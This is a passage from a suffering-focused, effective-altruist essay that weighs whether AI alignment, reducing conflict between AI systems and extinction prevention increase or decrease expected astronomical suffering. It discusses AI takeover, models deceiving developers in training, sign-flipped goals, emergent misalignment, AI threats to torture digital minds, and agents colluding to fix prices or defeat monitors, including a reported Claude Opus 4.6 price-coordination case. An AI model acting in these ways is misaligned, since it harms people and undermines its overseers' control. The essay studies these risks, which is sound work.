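The table shows how large this is relative to all expected suffering, assuming a 60% chance of human-run expansion, a 20% chance of AI-run expansion and a 20% chance of neither. The last column gives the fall in D that would cancel any added suffering.

| k | Change in expected suffering | As a share of the total | Fall in D needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.01D | +1.7% | 1.6% |
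| 0.5 | +0.005D | +0.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1.5 | −0.005D | −0.6% | None |

Let k be the amount of suffering in an AI-run expansion divided by the amount in a human-run one. If k = 0, AI-run expansion contains no suffering, so alignment has the same side effect as preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone. Both make human-run expansion, and the suffering it contains, more likely. If k = 1, alignment no longer has this side effect, and any improvement in how humans treat other minds reduces total suffering. If k is greater than 1, keeping humans in control reduces suffering even if they never treat other minds better.

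The formula assumes that humans and AI systems are equally likely to expand. If humans who keep control expand with probability h, and an AI that takes over expands with probability s, preventing takeovers reduces suffering only if k is above h/s. In a 2025 model, some effective altruists assumed for illustration that an aligned civilisation always expands and a misaligned AI does so half the time, which means k must be above 2. They point out that an AI needs less capability to kill everyone than to also survive without humans, and that developers may train AI systems not to value their own survival. But humans might also choose to stay on Earth. If they expand only half the time and a rogue AI does so 90% of the time, k only has to be above 0.56.

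The same effective altruists estimate, on contested assumptions about decision theory, that alien civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources we could otherwise reach. If the aliens caused as much suffering per star as we would, 84% of D would still occur after a takeover by a rogue AI that failed to expand. The threshold would then fall from 2 to 1.16, because takeovers that end expansion from Earth would prevent much less suffering.

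### Indifferent machines and interested humans

Gloor gives the main reason to think k is large, which is that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. It would do so, for example, if pain-like signals made its robot workers learn a little faster, or if detailed simulations of evolution slightly improved its forecasts. A compassionate AI might still run some simulations, but it would run fewer and coarser ones and accept slightly less efficient robots. Conflict between AI systems with different goals could raise k further.

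The main reason to think k is small is that humans value the existence of minds, which an indifferent AI wouldn't. An AI with human values might simulate wild nature because people find it beautiful, or fill virtual games with characters that can feel. Gloor also worries that humans might lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out, for example, insect-like digital minds. A rogue AI would ignore those minds too, but it would be less likely to create them.

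Which consideration matters more depends largely on how useful suffering is. Suppose a rogue AI's workers and simulations contain 10 units of suffering. Humans would halve that but add 2 units by creating minds they want for their own sake. The human-run future then contains 7 units, and k is about 1.4. If suffering is much less useful and the rogue AI creates only 1 unit, the human-run future contains 2.5 units and k is 0.4. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

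Recent assessments of human values have been fairly pessimistic. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that AI safety discussions overlook the danger of an uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed human values. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild-animal suffering or create digital suffering as a by-product. They write that aligning AI with present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment". 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that few if any past societies avoided both exploitation and routine torture, and that it would be suspicious if atrocities had stopped just before our own time.

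These are reasons to raise D, and a higher D lowers k if the suffering in an AI-run future stays the same. But Leighton and Veldran don't conclude that we should leave AI misaligned. They list suffering that a misaligned AI could cause, including cruelty used as a deterrent, and they call for both responsible human control and greater priority for preventing suffering.

Another effective altruist argued in 2026 that we have no good reason to presume that preventing AI takeover helps animals. Farms would hardly exist without humans in power, so keeping humans in power means more farmed-animal suffering even if people eventually ban farming. For animals to benefit overall, humans would have to improve wild animals' lives by more than farming harms farmed animals, and it is unclear whether they would improve them at all. An earlier writer had estimated a 65% chance that humans would reduce wild-animal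 suffering, mostly by accident as wild populations shrink. The 2026 author replied that we have no more reason to choose 65% than 37%, which would lead to the opposite conclusion. The author concludes only that the case for a benefit is inconclusive, not that AI safety harms animals. On a cosmic scale, a few more centuries of farming on Earth would barely affect k, and they matter more as evidence of how people treat beings whose suffering is profitable.

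Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that AI far more capable than humans could cause s-risks or help to prevent them. The formula combines both possibilities into a single number, which is convenient but hides how much AI-run futures could differ. An average k of 1.5 could mean that most takeovers are moderately bad, or that most contain very little suffering and a few contain an enormous amount.

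### Near misses

Alignment research could make those few worst cases more likely by producing a near miss, an AI that is almost aligned with human values but differs in a way that makes the outcome much worse than if nobody had tried to align it. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect description of everything humanity values and instructions to maximise it, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimises those values across every galaxy it can reach. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands happiness and fills space with minds that have depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind in the second case, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

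An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would be much less dangerous in this respect. Its goal would not involve suffering, so reversing that goal would only make it destroy paperclips.

Sign errors do happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide describes a 2019 case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model maximise them instead. Tomasik also mentions the hacking of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A campaign aide examined a fraudulent email and meant to call it "illegitimate", but typed "legitimate". A typo that produced gibberish would have done no harm. A literal sign flip in an advanced AI should be fairly easy to guard against with error-correcting memory, repeated checks and separate teams specifying the same goal, but subtler mistakes may be harder to catch.

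Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show why even very unlikely flips could matter:

1. Call the greatest amount of suffering that a civilisation could create 1 unit.
2. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of a unit.
3. An AI that successfully works to prevent suffering can remove at most that millionth.
4. An AI with the same goal reversed creates a whole unit.

If the chance of reversal is above one in a million, giving the AI this goal raises expected suffering. The problem is smaller for happiness, because a future with little happiness has little to lose. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is unsure whether its conclusion is right. He still thinks it is quite good for people who can study such dilemmas to care about suffering, but he is less sure about building that concern into an AI.

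Moral circle expansion could also backfire in these scenarios. If more people cared about insects, a SignFlip AI would torment insects too. In MisconfiguredMinds, simulating animals might take less computing power than simulating people. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power for one human might run 28 cows. Anyone who gives a cow more than 1/28 of a human's moral weight would consider the cow-filled future worse.

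Near misses can reverse the result of the k test. At k = 1.5, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control lowers expected suffering by 0.005D. If the same research also turns some ordinary takeovers into near misses containing 100D, a shift of only about 0.005 percentage points towards near misses cancels the benefit. If near misses contain 10D, the figure is about 0.06 points, and both shifts are too small for anybody to measure.

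The risk of a near miss probably rises and then falls as alignment improves. With no alignment research, AI wouldn't come close to human values, and with perfect research it would match them. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere between. More research increases the risk if we are before the peak and reduces it if we are past it.

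But this curve leaves out all other s-risks. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough of our values to avoid simulating the worst agony, such as that of being eaten alive, whereas an AI that wanted only paperclips would simulate it whenever doing so was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created very few sentient minds. Tomasik therefore doesn't think near misses are obviously worse on average than other outcomes, although the ones resembling SignFlip could be devastating enough to dominate the average.

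### Would a badly aligned AI miss the dartboard?

The most detailed argument about this took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, when Michael St Jules asked why we should expect a given piece of AI safety work to prevent more s-risk than it causes. He reasoned that safety work also reduces extinction risk, and that an AI that killed us would cause no astronomical suffering if it had no interest in minds for their own sake, no use for them, and no rivals left who cared about them. Preventing those extinctions would make some s-risks more likely.

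Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who disclosed a conflict of interest, replied that the AI St Jules had in mind was unlikely. He distinguished between an AI that tries to do what humans want, one that tries to do something weirdly and vaguely related to that, and one with totally random goals. He argued that everyone who builds an AI wants it to do as they intend, so even without safety researchers they would use obvious techniques that are good enough to rule out random goals but not to produce full alignment.

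Byrnes compared this to throwing darts. The bullseye is worth many points, because hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering. Other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI with goals near ours might create suffering minds. Missing the board scores zero. Byrnes thinks we will hit the board anyway, so better aim brings us closer to the bullseye. If we were otherwise going to miss, better aim could make things worse by causing us to hit a negative part of the board.

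Byrnes warned that his claim depended on the kind of AI he considered most likely. Other researchers fear systems that deceive their developers during training while pursuing an unrelated goal, and those could miss the board. Some evidence suggests that systems trained on human data land on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide mentions that Bing's chatbot displayed vengeful tendencies, possibly by imitating people. That supports Byrnes's premise, but vengefulness is a bad part of the board to hit.

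St Jules was not convinced that closer alignment helps, even if AI is certain to be at least roughly aligned. He saw a continuum from random goals to full alignment. If moving away from random goals increases s-risks by making an AI more interested in sentience, he asked, why wouldn't moving closer to full alignment do the same? A better-aligned AI might create more minds and might have more to fear from rivals' threats.

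I think Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange on average, but not at every point. Because his bullseye scores well, the score must rise somewhere on the way to it, but it could fall first. The scores on his dartboard follow the same shape as Tomasik's curve.

 

Byrnes then suggested that they meant different things by safety work. St Jules was worried about "ambitious value alignment", which tries to give an AI human values in full. Byrnes also counted research into whether anyone should attempt that, which might end in a strong recommendation against it. St Jules answered that the two are hard to separate in practice, because research on how machines can learn human values might later help somebody build a risky system, whatever the researchers recommended. Another commenter had pointed to the idea of designing AI so that small errors can't turn its goals into outcomes worse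 than extinction, and agreed with St Jules that this made value-learning research look risky.

### Direct and indirect effects

St Jules considered himself "clueless" about AI safety work, meaning that its possible benefits and harms were so uncertain that he couldn't justify calling it good or bad in expectation. Byrnes thought this too pessimistic. He gave the example of two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game, one of which studies the rules while the other throws them away and watches television. The first team has had no feedback and may come up with bad strategies, but he would still bet on it.

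Byrnes also proposed separating safety publications that help on some plausible views and harm on none from those that help on some and harm on others. He put most technical work in the first group, while St Jules put almost none there and called this the crux of their disagreement. St Jules quoted Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who found the AI projects he investigated nearly as likely to do harm as good. Byrnes replied that Muehlhauser mostly worked on governance, where he himself would expect more mixed effects than in technical research.

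The dispute then turned to how much weight to give speculative side effects. Byrnes argued that we should do a project that directly reduces an important s-risk if the only objection is that the world is complicated and anything could happen. A firefighter doesn't leave a wall burning because nobody can foresee every consequence of getting it wet. We should give up a clear and specific benefit only to avoid a harm that is about as clear and specific.

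St Jules said that he didn't rank effects by how direct they were, and that the harms he had raised could outweigh the benefits. But he conceded that longer chains of cause and effect might deserve less weight, because they are more fragile and more likely to have opposing effects that people have overlooked. Byrnes agreed that direct and indirect effects matter equally in principle. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether the harms were specific enough to take seriously.

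When alignment work makes human survival more likely by preventing an AI takeover, the benefit and the harm are about equally indirect. Both start with the prevented takeover and depend on what humans and AI systems would do with space, so discounting indirect effects doesn't favor either one. Such a discount applies better to the fear that a paper on value learning will contribute to someone else's dangerous project many years later.

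A participant called Ofer defended safety work on different grounds. He argued that because we understand so little, our best option may be a long period of careful reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, and that preventing AI catastrophes makes such a period more likely. He added that people who have built careers in AI safety, including himself, are probably biased towards believing that it does good.

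### Gloor's verdict

Gloor thinks alignment work is probably positive for downside-focused views, but with high variance. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they are very concerned with avoiding them. He is optimistic partly because he expects many researchers to prefer methods that fail gracefully, since that is sensible when a problem is unfamiliar and complex.

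The choice of method therefore matters more than the amount of alignment research. Gloor favours corrigible systems, which people can correct after deployment, because having that option leaves more time to notice a flaw. He thinks early systems should not be designed to capture human values in full. A safer first step might be a limited AI that helps keep the world stable and prevent arms races while people work out what to do next.

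In a later essay, Gloor found it harder to tell whether additional alignment work increases or decreases s-risks, since it makes some more likely and others less likely. He expected its effect to be smaller than that of work aimed directly at s-risks. He also argued that AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped. This resembles Byrnes's argument that random goals are not the realistic alternative, but Gloor drew a more cautious conclusion. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide likewise describes alignment as unlikely to be robustly positive, partly because it could give a malevolent person control of a powerful AI.

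Work aimed directly at s-risks can help even if alignment fails. Someone who expects an AI takeover regardless can still try to make the AI less likely to have a reversed goal or a desire to be cruel. In the k test, this work reduces the suffering in AI-run futures without shifting any probability from takeover to human control, so it has no side effect on human survival to offset.

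## Reducing conflict between AI systems

Aligned AI systems could still fight each other. If two rival governments each build an AI that does exactly what its government wants, the AIs will have conflicting goals too. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that alignment is not enough to prevent conflict between AI systems whose owners have diverging interests. Such a conflict could lead to some of the worst futures from a suffering-focused view, because it gives agents reasons to cause suffering deliberately. It could also destroy the AI systems, the humans around them, or both, so preventing it makes human survival more likely as a side effect.

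### Suffering as a weapon

Suppose one AI wants resources that a rival controls, and the rival cares about digital minds. The first AI can threaten to create and torture billions of these minds unless the rival gives way. It has no interest in torture for its own sake, but if the rival refuses, it may carry out the threat, either to make its next threat believable or because it bound itself in advance to do so.

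AI systems could also harm others out of retaliation or spite, which require less strategic reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide points out that people commonly want wrongdoers to suffer more than deterrence requires, and an AI trained on human data could imitate this tendency. Training could also select for a willingness to harm others, much as evolution may have done in humans.

### Why rational agents might fight

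War is wasteful, so rivals should usually prefer a compromise, as in Tomasik's example of the ecologists and animal welfarists. The political scientist James Fearon made the same observation about states and asked what prevents them from compromising.

Private information is one obstacle to peaceful agreement. Suppose two AI systems contest resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If both know they are evenly matched, each expects 40 from fighting, and any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. But if each privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60, and no division of 100 gives both 60. Talking may not help, since each gains by exaggerating its strength, and proving that strength could mean revealing a weapon the other would then learn to counter.

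Another obstacle is the inability to commit. Suppose the two systems are evenly matched today, but one is growing so fast that in ten years it would almost certainly win a fight. It would promise to respect an even split, but if nothing can hold it to that promise, its rival may expect to end up with almost nothing. Attacking now, for an expected 40, then looks better to the rival.

AI systems might overcome this obstacle more easily than people can, for instance by handing decisions to successors with instructions that others can audit. However, the ability to make binding commitments creates a new danger. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may lock in 60% before either learns what the other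 has done. Promising to back down if the demands clash doesn't obviously solve this, because a rival could exploit the promise by demanding more.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni adds that an AI might choose to stop receiving information about its rival's commitments so that the rival gains nothing by committing early. The rival might do the same. The two AIs could be bargaining over almost anything, including the norms for settling space.

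Some agents would fight even if they had full information and could make binding promises. Tomasik imagines an AI that values a single enormous mind in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give it only a quarter of the value, so it would rather fight for an even chance at all of it. Spite has a similar effect. An AI that counts a rival's loss as an equal gain for itself loses nothing on balance from a war in which each side loses 10.

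### Training, bargaining and surrogate goals

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, work on reducing conflict between AI systems is arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment work. Much of this work belongs to Cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

Training might make an AI system spiteful. In a constant-sum game such as chess, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so a system trained on many such games might learn to favor losses by others in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished experiments on whether this happens. The group has published more on a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which training a language model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations.

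One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad trait. Fitting the training data then requires less change to the model's general character, and the model shows the trait much less once the instruction is removed. However, a 2026 paper listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page found that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring the trait back. The Center announced in its *Summer Update 2026* that it would now concentrate on malevolent personalities.

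Better bargaining methods address the other causes of conflict. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make conditional commitments about revealing private information. Other researchers look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs could keep the demands they would have made anyway but agree to simulate a war if talks fail and honour the result. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues argue that when agents are transparent enough to each other, each has an incentive to use safe Pareto improvements to avoid catastrophic failures.

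A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two businesses. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob makes the AI agent that handles such decisions for him care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is as likely to succeed, but if she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

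Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum of money. A model passes if it gives in to the surrogate threat as often as it would originally have given in to the ordinary one.

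They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the idea, and another was fine-tuning, meaning further training on example responses. The other two were variants of a three-step procedure:

1. The model decides whether it faces a surrogate threat.
2. If so, it translates the threat into the ordinary threat it replaces.
3. It responds to the translation in a new context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

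Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did far better than the prompt. The three-step procedure interfered least with other behaviour, because it passes questions without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged.

This is encouraging but limited. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, and a choice between giving in and refusing is much simpler than a real negotiation. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write elaborate instructions before the models behaved sensibly enough to copy.

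Several problems remain even if the method works technically. Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about the burnt money. She also has no reason to choose the harmless threat if the agent cares equally about both, so DiGiovanni would make the agent care slightly more about the harmless one. An AI that knows conflict has become less harmful may demand more, as an insured driver may take more risks. Its demands would then clash more often with those of rivals that don't use the method.

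Developers might also rule out surrogate goals by accident. They could sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war between other AIs had wiped out humanity, nobody could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it cannot consult humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current models make commitments that would unwisely exclude safe Pareto improvements, but it says its capacity for this research is very limited.

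### What a war would have prevented

A war between AI systems could limit later suffering by destroying everyone able to settle space, killing humans who took no part in it, or wasting resources that would have gone into expansion. Preventing the war would also prevent these effects.

The earlier test for disasters that expansion might outlast, m(1 − q) > 1, applies to total destruction. Suppose a future without conflict contains 1 unit of suffering, and conflict triples the suffering in the futures that follow it. Preventing 100 conflicts then leaves 100 units. If 50 of those conflicts would have ended expansion, the other 50 would have led to 150 units, so prevention reduces suffering. If 80 would have ended it, the other 20 would have led to only 60 units. Prevention increases suffering only if more than two thirds of the conflicts would have ended expansion.

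Wasted resources lower this threshold. If a conflict permanently removes a fraction r of the resources available for expansion, preventing conflict reduces suffering only if m(1 − q)(1 − r) > 1, where m is now the suffering per unit of resources. The table shows the share of conflicts that would have to end expansion for prevention to add suffering.

| Conflict multiplies suffering by (m) | No permanent waste | 10% wasted | 30% wasted |
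|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 7% | Prevention always adds suffering |
| 1.5 | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 67% | 63% | 52% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 86% |

A war confined to the Solar System could not waste anywhere near 10% of the galaxy's resources. The survivors would start with fewer resources but replace what was lost as they spread. Permanent waste becomes important if rival civilisations use much of the territory they settle for weapons and defences, or destroy it to keep it from each other.

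The deaths of human bystanders have a less predictable effect. If an AI survives the war and settles space, the effect depends on how AI-run expansion compares with human-run expansion, as it does when a single AI takes over. If humans had already lost control before the war, their deaths would still be terrible but might make almost no difference to the total.

It is hard to believe that two thirds of AI conflicts would end expansion. The expert forecasts used earlier imply that about 7% of catastrophic nuclear wars and 33% of catastrophes from engineered pathogens would kill all humans. To end expansion, a war between AIs would also have to leave no AI able to expand. But most wars have a winner, and AI systems could store copies of themselves in many places. Those seeking resources also have a reason not to destroy everything they are fighting over.

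There are exceptions. An AI might build a doomsday device to make its threats credible and then have to use it. Early AI systems may also depend on power stations and chip factories that people run, so a war that killed those people could destroy the AIs too. A share above two thirds is therefore most plausible during a period when AI systems can kill everyone but can't yet maintain an economy without people. Once probes have left for many different stars, hardly any war could destroy them all.

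The tripling is harder to defend. If most conflicts ended quickly, with one AI disabling another, they might have little effect on later suffering. The average multiplier could still be about three if 98% of conflicts made the future no worse and 2% made it a hundred times as bad, for instance because someone carried out a threat to torture minds on an enormous scale. Conflict might also make every future somewhat worse by favouring ruthless winners. With m at only 1.2, prevention would backfire if more than 17% of conflicts ended expansion, which is much easier to imagine than the 67% required when m is 3.

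### Which remedies change survival most

A suffering reducer can prevent the worst suffering in a war without preventing the whole war. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major AI conflict before expansion, and that a fifth of such conflicts prevent expansion while the rest triple the suffering that follows. Suppose also that without a conflict, expansion is certain and contains 1 unit of suffering. The effects of each remedy are guesses.

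| Remedy | Chance of expansion | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.14 |
| Surrogate goals remove all the extra suffering | 98% | 0.98 |
| Surrogate goals remove half the extra suffering | 98% | 1.06 |
| Less spite: a quarter fewer conflicts, and half the extra suffering in the rest | 98.5% | 1.05 |
| Better bargaining methods: half as many conflicts | 99% | 1.07 |
| General cooperative ability: no conflicts | 100% | 1.00 |
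| General cooperative ability: no conflicts, and 20% more settlement | 100% | 1.20 |

If all the extra suffering comes from carried-out threats, perfect surrogate goals do slightly better than perfect peace on this measure, because they make those threats harmless without changing the chance that the conflict ends expansion. If half the extra suffering has other causes, such as the winner's ruthlessness, perfect peace does better. General cooperative ability is the most powerful remedy, but it would add suffering overall if it also increased settlement by more than 14%.

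Surrogate goals change only what happens when a threat is carried out, but they can also affect survival, because the original threat might have been to kill everyone. If an AI burns money instead of releasing a pathogen, people who would have died survive. In the example, surrogate goals that also prevented every conflict from ending expansion would raise the chance of expansion to 100% and expected suffering to 1.00. Surrogate goals affect survival least when they replace threats to create suffering.

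Agreeing to make a war less destructive can affect human survival far more. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half the influence over the values of a future superintelligence, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree in advance that, if talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Both AIs prefer this, and so would nearly everyone else. A pure negative utilitarian might not, because it could replace an empty future with one controlled by the winner of a power struggle.

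The "safe" in safe Pareto improvements applies only to the agents doing the bargaining, not to outsiders such as digital minds that both AIs are willing to exploit. Even a simulated war could cause suffering if the simulation were detailed enough to contain sentient soldiers. Surrogate goals carry less of this risk, as long as the surrogate is harmless to everyone and not just to the AI's owner.

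### Cooperation against outsiders

Teaching AI systems to cooperate could also help them collude. Hammond and colleagues define collusion as cooperation where we want competition. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. The model later noted that its "pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that more capable models were substantially better at working together in malicious scenarios.

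The skills that would let AI systems collude to fix prices could also affect how space is settled. Some safety proposals rely on one AI to monitor another, and these fail if the two collude. A group of AIs might cooperate to disempower humans and then divide up space peacefully. Such a settlement would avoid the suffering that war causes, but it could still contain many suffering workers whose interests none of the AIs represented. It might also be larger than a settlement by rivals who kept destroying each other's work.

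In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that agents can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are closely related to the ability to coerce. For example, an AI that understands what a rival fears can offer better bargains but also make more effective threats.

One reply is to choose narrower research, such as work on surrogate goals, which don't require an AI to become better at persuading, forming coalitions or making secret agreements. DiGiovanni also aims for methods that leave each side's demands unchanged, so that an AI becomes neither more aggressive nor easier to exploit. Some danger remains, because making commitments credible requires technology that could also support collusion. But these methods change an AI much less than making it better at cooperation in general,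 and it should be easier to tell whether they have worked.

The other reply is that companies will build cooperative AI anyway, because businesses want agents that can negotiate and work in teams. Altruistic funding for general cooperative skills may therefore do little good or harm. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but might first make hasty commitments that rule them out. If so, preventing those commitments is a better use of a small research budget than teaching AI systems skills they would soon learn without help.

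## How large the side effects are across the five cases

Surrogate goals could prevent a great deal of suffering while barely changing the chance of expansion. Preventing an engineered pandemic might do more to make expansion likely than to make it better. The other projects fall in between. The table compares all the projects for someone who gives suffering overwhelming weight. It splits two of the five cases, separating nuclear wars from engineered pandemics and surrogate goals from general cooperative skills, because they differ.

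| Work | How it helps people survive | Effect on expansion | Effect on conditional suffering | Likely net effect on suffering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war | Directly | Small, since survivors would probably rebuild | Avoids a harsher recovery and perhaps an AI race | Probably a slight reduction | Forecasts of deaths, guesses about recovery |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | Directly | Larger, since more of these could kill everyone | The same | Unclear | Forecasts that differ a hundredfold |
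| Better institutions | Fewer wars | Small, though growth may add a little | Better bargains and better terms for settling space | Probably a slight reduction | Good on small wars, poor on the rest |
| Moral circle expansion | Fewer wars, more effort against extinction | Very small | Better treatment of each mind, but perhaps more minds | Probably a reduction, with some risk of backfiring | Surveys of attitudes, almost nothing on digital minds |
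| Aligning AI | Fewer AI takeovers | Small if a rogue AI would expand too | Fewer indifferent AIs, but perhaps more near misses | Unclear | Theory and a few analogies |
| Surrogate goals | Barely | Almost none | Makes the worst threats harmless | A reduction, if the method works | Early experiments on language models |
| General cooperative skills for AI | Fewer AI wars | Small, but settlements might be larger | Less conflict, more collusion | Probably a slight reduction | Theory and simulated markets |

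Because the projects differ so much in scale, their side effects need to be measured relative to their benefits. If a catastrophe that people survive makes the later future 17% worse by encouraging an AI race, preventing nuclear wars adds about 0.4 units of suffering for each unit it removes, and preventing engineered pandemics adds about 2.9. These two figures use the experts' forecasts of how often such disasters kill everyone. Switching to proportional representation adds about 0.4 units on favourable guesses and 1.7 on sceptical ones. Preventing AI wars adds an eighth of a unit if a fifth of the wars would have ended expansion and the rest would have tripled the suffering that followed. Surrogate goals add nothing if they change only what happens to the victims of a threat.

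All those inputs are uncertain, but the order makes sense, because work aimed at survival makes every kind of surviving future more likely, including the terrible ones, while work aimed at one bad outcome mostly changes that outcome. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* separates work designed to prevent extinction, such as biosecurity, from work on global coordination, which improves the futures people survive into and also makes survival more likely. It puts moral circle expansion and "worst-case" AI safety research in a separate group, because neither has survival as a main goal.

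DiGiovanni, replying to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, argues that people whose main aim is to prevent extinction will work on the risks most likely to cause it, and so will prevent fewer of the disasters that humanity would survive. This weakens a common defense of extinction prevention, that it also prevents these smaller disasters, which suffering reducers have reason to fear.

Alignment is an exception to this pattern. It is directly about survival, but it may hardly change the chance of expansion, because a rogue AI would probably settle space too. The other projects would share the advantage of hardly changing that chance if someone else were going to settle our part of space.

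### If other civilisations would take our place

Riché (2025) explores that possibility in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that ours could have used, and would do about as much good or harm with them. If so, it hardly matters whether humanity expands, and longtermists should worry much more about what an expanding humanity would do.

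If humanity died out, Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would take 84% or more of the resources we would have used, and a conservative estimate is 64%. Both figures come from models of how often civilisations arise and how they spread, combined with an unusual way of weighing possible worlds. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains exact copies of you, who will decide as you do. In *evidential decision theory*, you judge an act by what it would be evidence for, so you count what all your copies achieve. A universe crowded with civilisations holds more of these copies, so your decision achieves more there and that universe gets more weight. This effect has a limit, because your copies must also see no sign of aliens, which becomes rare once aliens are everywhere. In the conservative model, a civilisation like ours gets about 5% of the universe within its reach. If it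 died out, its neighbours would take 64% of that share and the other 36% would go unused.

If someone counts only what they themselves cause, as in *causal decision theory*, Riché reports that others' share is likely to be below 50% in one model and below 1% in the other. So the 84% depends at least as much on decision theory as on astronomy. It also assumes that civilisations spread as far and as fast as they can. Some stars would burn out before other civilisations reached them, and Riché guesses that allowing for this lowers the 84% to about 79%.

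Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. If nobody else would expand, conditional suffering has to fall by 0.11% to cancel the side effect. If equally bad civilisations would take 84% of the space, saving humanity adds only 16% as much suffering, and a fall of about 0.02% is enough. The table shows how the required fall changes if the others cause more or less suffering than we would with the same resources.

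| Share others would take | Half as much suffering | As much suffering | One and a half times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 64% | 0.08% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| 84% | 0.06% | 0.02% | No fall needed |

In the bottom right cell, human survival reduces suffering by itself. At a share of 84%, this happens when the others are more than 1.19 times as bad as us.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect aliens to be worse, because the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend on human biology and culture. DiGiovanni is less sure, because people have extended concern from their own tribe to strangers and some animals, but they have also built factory farms and committed genocides, and they show more planned aggression than other primates. Both essays allow that aliens who cared about nothing we recognise might create both less suffering and less happiness than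 we would.

There may be no aliens at all. The usual way to estimate their number is to multiply the number of suitable planets by a best guess for each step towards a detectable civilisation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object that a single guess hides our uncertainty about some of these steps, which spans many orders of magnitude. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a million other civilisations and a 90% chance of none, the average is 100,000 even though we are probably alone. Using realistic ranges instead, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find a substantial probability that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life.

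Searches have found nothing to contradict them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a survey that looked for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious cases. But the lack of signs is weaker evidence than it seems. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets on which life arises, evolves and sometimes dies out at various rates, and conclude that if Earth's history is typical, we should probably expect no contact. The "grabby aliens" model also emphasises a selection effect. A young species can look for aliens only where no expanding civilisation has arrived yet, so it may find its surroundings empty even if one is on the way.

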